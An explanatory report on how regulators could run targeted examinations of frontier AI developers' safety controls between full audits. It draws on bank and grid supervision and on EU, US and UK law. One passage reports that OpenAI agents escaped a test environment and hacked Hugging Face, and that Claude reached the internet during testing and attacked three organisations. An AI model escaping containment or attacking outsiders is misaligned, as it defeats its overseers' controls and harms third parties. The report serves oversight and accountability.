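# Targeted Regulatory Examinations of AI Safety Controls Between Full Audits

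## What is a targeted examination, and how does it differ from a full audit?

A targeted examination is a review in which a regulator, or an expert acting for it, checks only one named control, risk or concern at an organisation. The term comes from American banking, where supervisors run such reviews alongside periodic examinations of the whole bank. Lawmakers and AI developers are now working out comparable arrangements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

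Suppose auditors approve a developer's misuse classifier in January as part of its annual audit. The classifier is a smaller model that screens users' requests and blocks those seeking help with, say, a biological weapon. In April the developer replaces it with a new one, and in May a regulator wants to know whether the new one works. The regulator can't find out from the January report, because the auditors tested the old classifier, and the next audit is eight months away. Repeating the whole audit would answer the question, but it would also require a lot of work on matters the regulator isn't asking about.

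A targeted examination covers only the classifier. Examiners review and report on the new system, the tests the engineers ran before the switch, and how the system has handled live traffic since. A good result gives the regulator reason to trust the classifier as it stood in May, but it isn't evidence that the developer guards its models well against theft.

### Controls, frameworks and kinds of review

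A safety control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Examples include the classifier, a restriction on which employees can copy a model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), and a release gate, which is a rule that the developer can't release a model until a named person has approved its test results. A safety framework is the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and which controls it then applies. A developer may have a sensible framework but a classifier that misses half of what it should catch, or a good classifier that no policy requires it to keep.

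The terms "audit" and "examination" overlap in ordinary use. An audit compares what an organisation does with a stated set of criteria, usually at regular intervals, and the organisation commonly chooses and pays the auditor. A full audit is broad enough to support an overall conclusion about compliance or safety. In an examination, the regulator chooses the subject and either does the work itself or has an expert do it. Bank examiners can work this way because the law gives them access to the bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits and supervises many of the banks that hold them. Its *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025) states that FDIC staff must have access to all of a bank's records and employees during an examination. Regulators' powers over AI developers are newer and differ from law to law.

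An inspection is usually a first-hand check of the condition of a place, its equipment or its records, and "inspection" is the usual term in nuclear power. Bank supervisors use the word more loosely. For example, the FDIC refers to "inspections" of holding companies and "examinations" of the banks they own.

A model evaluation, by contrast, measures how an AI system behaves on a set of tasks or prompts. For example, someone could send ten thousand harmful requests through the new classifier and count how many it stops. An examiner would want that number as evidence, but it wouldn't show whether the tested version is the one in service, whether staff act on the alerts, or whether some customers are exempt from screening. An examination can look into those questions too.

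### The bank supervisory cycle

The FDIC shares the supervision of American banks with two other federal agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. All three follow a timetable that dates from a 1991 act of Congress. Every insured bank must have a full-scope, on-site examination at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small and sound. The OCC calls this minimum frequency and scope the supervisory cycle.

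A full-scope examination leads to a rating of the whole bank. Examiners judge its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and the initials give the rating its name, CAMELS. They rate each component, and the bank overall, from 1 (best) to 5. The FDIC has its examiners set the overall, or "composite", rating by weighing the components according to the bank's situation, not by averaging them. They give special consideration to management because so much of a bank's risk depends on how its managers respond to new conditions.

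This rating also determines what counts as a full examination. The FDIC considers an examination full-scope if its procedures are sufficient to evaluate all six components and complete the mandatory pages of the report. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), the central booklet of its examiners' handbook, adds other requirements, including a review of the bank's anti-money-laundering programme and a check on its compliance with the national flood insurance programme. At least some of the work must take place on site.

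A bank qualifies for the longer, 18-month interval if it is small and well capitalised, holds a 1 or 2 both for management and overall, is under no formal enforcement order and has not recently changed hands. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (1996) put the size limit at $250 million in assets for the best-rated banks and $100 million for those rated good. The OCC's current booklet and the FDIC's manual of October 2025 still give $3 billion, but Congress has since doubled that to $6 billion. The three agencies announced the matching change to their own rules in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). As many as 188 community banks may qualify as a result, as Sanneh reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026). The interval is still a maximum, and the Federal Reserve can examine a bank more often if its ratings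 or finances give cause, as the law firm Sheppard noted in *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

The OCC has also loosened what examiners must do in each cycle. Its bulletin *Examinations* (2025) removed, from January 2026, every examination requirement for community banks that was based on OCC policy rather than statute or regulation. The OCC counts banks with up to $30 billion in assets as community banks, so the change reaches well beyond the smallest banks. Examiners previously had to test flood-insurance transactions at least once every three cycles and, by default, follow up each quarter on matters they had told a bank to correct. They now decide whether and when to do so based on risk. The full-scope examination remains because Congress requires it.

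Both changes make what happens between full examinations more important. On an 18-month cycle, a control that passed in January and changed in April could run for fifteen months before the next full examination. The agencies are keeping their off-site monitoring, in which OCC examiners study financial indicators every quarter and talk to managers about changes in operations, risk management and staff. Examiners would learn of the April change if it affected those indicators or a manager mentioned it, but testing the new control would be a separate step.

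### Reviews that fall short of the full examination

In 1996 the OCC applied the term "targeted examination" to "any examination that does not fulfill all of the requirements of the statutory examination". Its current booklet, last revised in substance in 2019, uses the term "target examination" and still holds that such an examination cannot meet the statutory requirement alone, though it may meet part of it. A target examination can cover a product such as credit cards, a function such as internal audit, or a whole category of risk. Examiners generally communicate their conclusions in a supervisory letter, whereas a full-scope examination ends in a formal report.

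Read literally, this definition covers both a brief look at one lending product and a near-complete examination that omits a single required item. A narrower definition is more useful for AI safety controls. Under it, the regulator names the control or concern at the outset, and the result does not support a judgement about the developer as a whole.

The FDIC uses "limited-scope examination" and "visitation" interchangeably for any review that falls below the full-scope minimum. None of these reviews satisfies the statute. Examiners may conduct one because a bank's risk profile has changed, because something adverse or unusual has happened, or to check whether the bank is correcting a known deficiency. An AI regulator might have similar reasons. After an enforcement action, the FDIC expects to schedule such a review within six months, with particular attention to the main cause of the bank's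 trouble. A newly chartered bank generally gets one in its first six months of operation, before its first full-scope examination.

The FDIC allows more use of ratings than the narrow sense of the term would. If a limited-scope review has gone deep enough, examiners may assign component ratings and even a composite rating. They carry forward the previous examination's ratings for components they have not sufficiently reviewed, so a new composite can rest partly on old evidence. This does little harm if the unexamined parts of the bank have changed little, but it would have been a problem for the hypothetical regulator. If the regulator had examined protection against theft that May and carried forward the classifier's January pass, it would have vouched for a system that no outsider had checked.

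### One firm, many firms, or all the time

In the 2019 edition of *Supervisory Developments*, part of its regular report on supervision, the Federal Reserve divided its work on large banks into targeted or firm-specific examinations, horizontal examinations and continuous monitoring. A firm-specific examination takes account of one bank's particular activities, risks and unresolved problems. A horizontal examination covers the same subject at several firms at once so that supervisors can compare how risky the firms are. The Federal Reserve's example is a twice-yearly review of large loans that several lenders share. In continuous monitoring, supervisors keep in regular contact with a firm's staff and senior managers, follow its finances, and watch for new risks, operational changes and progress on fixing problems.

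The mix of examinations a bank receives depends on its size. Community banks had one examination per cycle, with off-site surveillance in between, while regional banks had a few targeted reviews. In 2018, nearly half of the examinations at the largest, systemically important firms were horizontal, while more than three-quarters of those at the next tier of large and foreign banks were firm-specific. Federal Reserve staff spent about 17,000 hours on the average regional bank that year and more than 55,000 on each of the largest firms.

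Until 2025, the Federal Reserve included all or nearly all of its large and foreign banks outside the systemically important group in horizontal reviews, with a uniform scope. From 2026, according to the latest edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the reviews are smaller, their scope may differ from firm to firm, and some firms may be in none of them. The agency will hold a review only where it judges that the benefits outweigh the costs, and it will not criticise a firm merely for falling short of the best practice among its peers. The Federal Reserve expects the change to direct attention to the risks that matter most at each firm. It may well do so, but firms are harder to compare when they have not answered the same questions. These policies are still changing. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), issued on 24 September,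 provides guidance on issues that its earlier statements had not addressed.

A horizontal review would suit an AI regulator that had found a weakness in one developer's new classifier and suspected that other developers' classifiers shared it. The table compares the four kinds of review, using banking practice as the model.

| Kind of review | Scope | Trigger | Duration | Kind of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
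| Full audit (in banking, the full-scope examination) | The whole organisation; in a bank, all six rated components | The calendar: every 12 to 18 months | A discrete period at most banks; spread over a year at larger or riskier ones | An overall opinion or rating |
| Targeted examination | One control, product, function or risk at one organisation | A change, an incident, an earlier finding, or the supervisor's plan | As long as the question needs | A finding on that subject, usually in a letter |
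| Horizontal review across firms | One subject at several firms | A risk that the firms may share | One round, which the supervisor may repeat | A finding for each firm, with a comparison |
| Continuous monitoring | Whatever data, internal reports and regular meetings bring up | None; it runs throughout the cycle | No fixed end | An early warning, a revised rating or plan, or a decision to examine |

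### Building a full examination out of targeted ones

Full and targeted examinations are less distinct at large banks, because supervisors there often build a full examination from several targeted ones. The OCC accepts two ways of meeting the statutory requirement. Examiners usually conduct one comprehensive examination at a community bank, but at midsize and large banks they more often combine several activities from the same supervisory cycle. For example, they may review information technology through several target examinations and combine the results into one assessment for the cycle. They may review a bank's anti-money-laundering programme the same way.

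The FDIC says it examines its larger, more complex or riskier banks in stages over the year. Examiners first plan the year's activities and how they will evaluate each CAMELS component. They then make a series of on-site targeted reviews, and after each one they send the bank's board and management a letter with the findings. Between reviews they monitor the bank and talk to its managers. At the end of the cycle they issue a report that combines the findings and assigns the ratings. One examiner-in-charge oversees the whole process.

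A series of targeted examinations can add up to a full one because the agencies decide in advance what a full examination must cover, and because the examiners make a separate, final judgement across all of it. Doing more targeted examinations is not enough by itself, since ten reviews of credit cards would still not cover liquidity. Examiners also need to monitor the bank between reviews, because the earliest review may be most of a year old when the final report comes out.

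A regulator assembling a full audit of an AI developer in this way would need a comparable list of all the risks and controls, and someone responsible for judging them together. Without these, a review of the classifier in May and one of weight security in November would support only separate conclusions about each. If the engineers replaced the classifier again in September, the examiners would have to examine the new one before they could count the May result towards a conclusion about the year.

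## Who can examine an AI developer's safety controls today?

American bank supervisors have a legal right of access and conduct periodic full examinations, but AI regulators have only part of this arrangement. The European Union can compel a developer to open its models to testing but doesn't require periodic audits. Illinois's law provides for annual audits from 2028. New York and California rely mainly on reports that developers write themselves, while the American federal government and the United Kingdom depend largely on what developers agree to. The important questions about each regime are who may examine a developer, what may trigger an examination, what the developer must hand over, and whether there are full audits between which targeted examinations could take place.

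### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act applies to "providers", the companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Nearly all of them must document their models. Article 55 also requires providers of models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (Fortune, 2026). The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

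The lightest of these powers is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply, and it remains responsible for any errors even if its lawyers reply for it.

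The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself on either of two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can assess whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, and need not request information first. In both cases it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

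Suppose a developer replaced its misuse classifier in April, and the AI Office wanted to know whether the new one works. It could ask for the engineers' test results. If these didn't settle the question, it could run its own tests. If it suspected that the new classifier was letting through requests for help with biological weapons, it could begin an evaluation on the ground of systemic risk without first asking for the results.

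One possible trigger is an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its facts and reasons, and at least a simple majority of its members must agree, according to the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office can act without an alert. It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported. ("GPAI" is the Act's abbreviation for general-purpose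 AI.)

### How an EU evaluation would work

The European Commission set out the practical details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access to a model, its decision must name the technical means, the components and the deadline. The decision may also set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not delay the tests.

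The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and can extend to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators may be able to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation does not limit it to that. The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider with those logs could read the test prompts and adjust its classifier to block exactly those prompts.

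These rules would suit a targeted examination because the Commission must state a purpose and can request only access that fits it. It is less certain how well they would cover the hypothetical classifier. The classifier is a separate model, so an evaluator given only the main model's weights would not see it. With access to the hosting infrastructure, an evaluator could see which version of the classifier is in service and which customers bypass it. But the Act refers to evaluating "the general-purpose AI model", and a provider might argue that this does not include a filter around the model. The Commission could reply that Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to assess the provider's compliance, and that the provider's duties include reducing systemic risk. Neither argument has been tested in practice yet.

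Articles 90 to 94 also do not expressly allow the AI Office to enter a provider's offices or interview its employees, whereas American bank examiners have access to a bank's staff. The AI Office could ask in writing how employees respond to the classifier's alerts. It could also ask in a "structured dialogue", a discussion it may open before demanding access to the model. Article 92 lists internal testing, safeguards and procedures among the subjects of such a dialogue.

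The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list created through such a call, directly from the scientific panel, or through an ordinary procurement procedure. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff with an AI company, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, not every past contract disqualifies an expert. The provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission decides what to do about them.

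### What the Commission can do with the result

If the evaluation finds a problem, the European Commission may request corrective measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Evaluations are especially important for safety controls because the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representation, without an evaluation, but that clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. A provider can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

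The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can investigate and carry out an evaluation without first opening penalty proceedings. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

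Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, also gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers and sellers have under EU product law. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is urgent, hear the company first.

The Act does not require regular audits of a model provider as a whole. Evaluators who looked at one control would therefore lack the recent overall judgement that bank examiners start from. They would have the provider's own documents, many of which follow the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can sign to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55.

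Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code leaves providers too much room to decide what needs justifying. One example is from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanied the model. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible because it risks overstating a dangerous ability rather than missing one. She objects that OpenAI presented the choice like any other technical detail, and that no rule required it to do otherwise. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and require them to explain each one. This would help in a targeted examination, because access is not enough if examiners don't know what standard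 the developer has applied.

### The first EU requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more accurate, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

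One set of requests concerned safety and security, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor models already on the market. Another set, on copyright and training data summaries, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for some AI systems, a company has no duty to answer a "simple" request, according to Mondaq. Article 91 contains no such exception for model providers, who "shall supply" what the Commission requests.

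The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed serious incidents in July. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

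Reports differ on how the requests relate to these incidents. In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), drawing on the German outlet Heise, described formal requests to several companies as a response to the incidents. Bloomberg's unnamed sources date the Commission's questions about the incidents to October. Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), reported that the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the two companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. This is close to the start of a targeted examination, because the regulator has named a concern and demanded evidence about it, but so far that evidence consists of the companies' written answers.

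Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The outcome will affect which controls the AI Office can examine. A misuse classifier on a public product is clearly in use on the market, but a sandbox, the isolated environment in which a developer tests a model, may matter most before release. If the research exemptions cover that period, the AI Office could have trouble examining the sandbox, one of the controls that failed in July.

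In early December 2026, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models, etailment reported. Its AI Office had over 40 people in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

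### Hungary's proposal for resident teams

Hungary wants the EU to place its own safety teams inside frontier laboratories. In an October paper, it proposed a "Frontier AI Safety Team" that could slow or stop development, Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán*. The evaluators would be vetted and security-cleared in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which cites Politico. Hungary also asked for a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model.

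A resident team would be closer to continuous monitoring than to a targeted examination. It might learn that a classifier had been replaced the day it happened, whereas the AI Office has to learn of it from documents, complaints or an incident. The plan is still a proposal, and a power to stop development would go well beyond an evaluator's powers under Article 92. Finland and Estonia have made the more modest request for an independent European capacity to assess the most advanced models.

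### New York's new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm DWT, the final version covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and make their models available in New York. Most of the detailed duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million.

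The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office will monitor compliance and can write rules. Large developers must pay a share of its costs and file a disclosure statement with it, which they must renew every two years or when important facts change. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the department, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models.

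Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

DWT's account lists all these duties but no power for the office to enter a developer, interview its engineers or test a control. In the classifier example, a right to receive reports falls far short of such a power. A developer can replace a classifier without releasing a new model or materially changing its published framework, so the replacement might not lead to any new publication. The quarterly summaries cover internal use, but the classifier screens outside customers. If it misses half of the requests it should block, the failure counts as a critical safety incident only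 if it results in harm of the kind listed in the act. The office might not learn of the problem, and if it did, it would have to rely on what the developer chose to show it or on some other legal power.

The department may be able to narrow this gap through its rules, since the act lets it adopt any rules needed to implement it. For instance, it could ask for more detail about how developers test their controls. Whether it could give itself a right to examine those controls is a harder legal question. It has relevant experience, because it already examines the banking and insurance firms it supervises.

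### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and was the model for much of New York's law. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the office, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to DWT, SB 53 does not give the agency in charge broad power to write rules, unlike New York's law.

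*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. Its provisions for verification are much less developed than those for disclosure. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not authorise a state official to go in and test a control. The report acknowledges that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

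Two other California bills addressed parts of that problem. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In those versions, neither bill would have given a public agency the right to run a targeted examination itself.

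Illinois has moved closest to requiring periodic full audits. Its SB 315, which Ziosi and her co-authors count among the frameworks that California inspired, provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit requirement does not by itself give a state agency the right to examine controls between audits, so a control that changed after one audit could go unchecked until the next.

These state laws may also face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards New York's and California's as prime targets.

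### Voluntary access in the United States and Britain

The main federal reviewer of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary. CAISI can test what a developer gives it, but it has no power under them to demand more or to fine a developer that declines. The agreements also focus mainly on evaluating models, not on how a developer's staff operate its controls.

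An executive order cannot turn this into a general right of examination. The president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but only Congress can create a new power over private companies. President Biden's order of October 2023 used an older defence-production statute to require developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his own Executive Order 14409 is subject to the same limit. At the end of July 2026, his administration was approaching a deadline to set its own rules, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026).

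On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The Accord could lead to regular outside audits, which the federal system now lacks, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company replaced a control between audits, the Accord would not give a regulator the legal right to examine the new one. Agencies with general investigative powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, can still demand documents from AI companies under consumer-protection law.

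The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a specialist government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator and has no statutory right to examine a developer's safety controls, and British law does not require periodic full audits of frontier developers. The limits of this voluntary arrangement became clear in 2026, when Anthropic did not give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, as Martino Lena recounts, the company committed to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but she objects that the company was free to decide in each case. An examiner with legal powers would not have depended on its choice.

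### No completed examination so far

By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly reported completing a targeted examination of a frontier developer's safety control. The AI Office has come closest by sending written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. CAISI and the UK institute have tested models and safeguards, but only by agreement and without a regulator's powers. The table shows what each regime provides.

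| Regime and status | Who may look | What may trigger a look | What the developer must hand over | Periodic full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act; enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | The AI Office, or outside experts whom the Commission appoints | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk, including after an alert from the scientific panel | Documents and answers; for an evaluation, access that can include weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | None |
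| New York RAISE Act; in force from January 2027 | A new state office receives reports; DWT describes no examination power | Incidents, the filing timetable and changes to models or frameworks | Incident reports, disclosure statements and regular risk summaries | None by an outsider; the developer reviews its own framework each year |
| California SB 53; in force since January 2026 | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the law contains no examination power | Incidents and the reporting timetable | Incident reports and risk summaries, plus published frameworks | None |
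| Illinois SB 315; audits from 2028 | Auditors | The calendar | Evidence for the audit | Annual |
| CAISI agreements; voluntary | CAISI | A new model, or a joint decision to test | What the developer agrees to provide | None |
| White House Accord; voluntary | An external auditor | The company's own arrangements | Nothing that a court can enforce | An external auditor, but no legal duty to have one |
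| United Kingdom; voluntary | The AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | What the developer agrees to provide | None |

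## How is a targeted examination designed and carried out?

No examination of an AI developer has been completed yet, so regulators have to borrow methods from other industries. In the 1990s, American bank supervisors wrote detailed guides to planning an examination, requesting documents and reporting findings. The electricity grid is a closer technical precedent because examiners there check cybersecurity controls by looking at equipment lists, staff access and logs. Six regional bodies audit power companies on behalf of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability. These bodies also run "spot checks", which work much like targeted examinations because they cover only selected standards.

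### What starts an examination

Staff at the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), one of the six regional bodies, can begin a spot check at any time under NPCC's *Procedure for Conducting Spot Checks* (2025). They may be responding to a grid disturbance, an operating problem or a complaint. They may want to confirm that a company has dealt with a finding from an earlier audit, or that it correctly certified its own compliance. They may also choose a company at random.

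All of these triggers can arise at an AI developer. An incident might be a customer obtaining instructions for making a toxin. A complaint might come from an employee who says that nobody reads the misuse classifier's alerts. If auditors found in January that alerts went unread for days, the regulator could return in May to check whether staff were reading them sooner.

In the running example, the trigger is a material change, the developer's replacement of its classifier in April. A change is harder to judge if the developer keeps the same classifier but makes it slightly less sensitive because it was blocking too many biology students. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which customers reach the model, and specify in advance which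 changes require a new review. The paper acknowledges that experts do not yet agree on how large such a change must be. A regulator could adopt a simple rule, such as treating any change as material if it alters the classifier's decision on more than one in a thousand of a fixed set of test requests.

Internal auditors, who check their own company's controls and report to its board, face a similar choice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests unscheduled reviews when someone discovers a new kind of jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), when there are oddities in the logging, or when managers release a model without the required safety approval.

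Random selection is useful because the other triggers usually depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. If a classifier fails silently, there may be no incident report or complaint. A developer that knows it could be examined in any month also has a reason to keep the classifier working year-round.

### How often to look

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of review to how fast the thing under review changes. They propose three cadences:

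- **Periodic deep assessment**, for example once or twice a year, for slow-moving parts of the organisation such as governance, safety culture, release gates and incident response.
- **Event-triggered review** after a training run, a release, further training of an existing model or an incident. Reviewers would check whether the developer applied its controls and made sound decisions about risk.
- **Continuous automated monitoring** for what changes fastest, including model behaviour, configuration drift and patterns of use. Software would log changes and send an alert when a system departed from the approved settings.

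The classifier needs all three kinds of oversight. Its replacement in April calls for an event-triggered review. The settings that determine which requests it blocks can change within minutes, so only automated monitoring could keep up with them. An annual audit is probably enough for the rule that a named manager must approve a new classifier, because that rule may stay the same for years.

Besides speed of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a control matters to the overall risk and how uncertain the reviewers are. Grid supervisors already do something similar. Under NERC's *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP)*, regional bodies choose their monitoring tools, and the frequency and depth of their checks, according to the risk each company poses. They set common priorities every year, most recently in NERC's *2026 CMEP IP*.

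More frequent reviews also take up more staff time, including time engineers would otherwise spend on safety work. Gomez and colleagues found that formal internal audits more than once a year are rarely documented even in high-risk industries, because each takes weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting. For unexpected problems, they recommend shorter reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. Even these are slow compared with AI development. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, so a developer could be halfway to its next release before the reviewers finished.

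### Deciding the scope

Examiners begin by writing a plan, which the Federal Reserve's *Framework for Risk-Focused Supervision of Large Complex Institutions* (1997) calls a scope memorandum. It sets out the objectives, the activities and risks under review, the procedures, the sampling method, the work that examiners can do off site, and how far they will rely on the bank's own controls and audits. The OCC's *Examination Planning and Control* (1997) adds staff assignments, a timetable, and rules for communicating with the bank. Both agencies have changed many of their rules since 1997, so the deadlines in these guides may no longer apply, but the sequence of steps is still a useful model.

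The memorandum's main objective might be to test the developer's claim that the new classifier blocks at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. It would state that protection against theft of the model is outside the scope. Without that limit, the examiners could spend their time on whatever they happened to notice.

The amount of testing depends on how reliable the organisation's own systems are. The Federal Reserve told examiners to test only enough transactions to confirm that reliable systems worked, and to test more where they found the systems unreliable. The new classifier has been in service for only a few weeks, so the examiners have little reason to start with light testing.

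The examiners could still use the tests the engineers ran before the switch. NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) allows grid examiners to rely on a company's own sampling, but they must first verify that it is unbiased, independent, complete, statistically based and well documented. A sample containing only requests the old classifier had blocked would fail this check, because it leaves out everything the old classifier missed.

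Scope can also change during the work. OCC examiners could stop early if preliminary results answered the question, or look further if they found a problem. NPCC staff can expand a spot check. Examiners should record the reason for any expansion, since otherwise a review of one classifier could turn into an unplanned audit.

### Asking for evidence

The OCC had its examiners contact a bank's management four to six weeks before an examination. At least three weeks before the start, they sent a request letter with the date, scope, objectives and a list of the material they wanted. The Federal Reserve's equivalent is the entry letter. Federal Reserve examiners were to ask only for documents that their procedures required and that supervisors didn't already have. They were also to separate documents the bank should send in advance from those it should keep ready on site, such as minutes and audit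 papers.

In an entry letter about the classifier, the examiners would ask for the engineers' test results, the record of who approved the replacement, the instructions for handling alerts, and a description of the logs. They would also ask for a list of every product, customer and server that sends requests through the classifier. They need this list before they can draw a sample.

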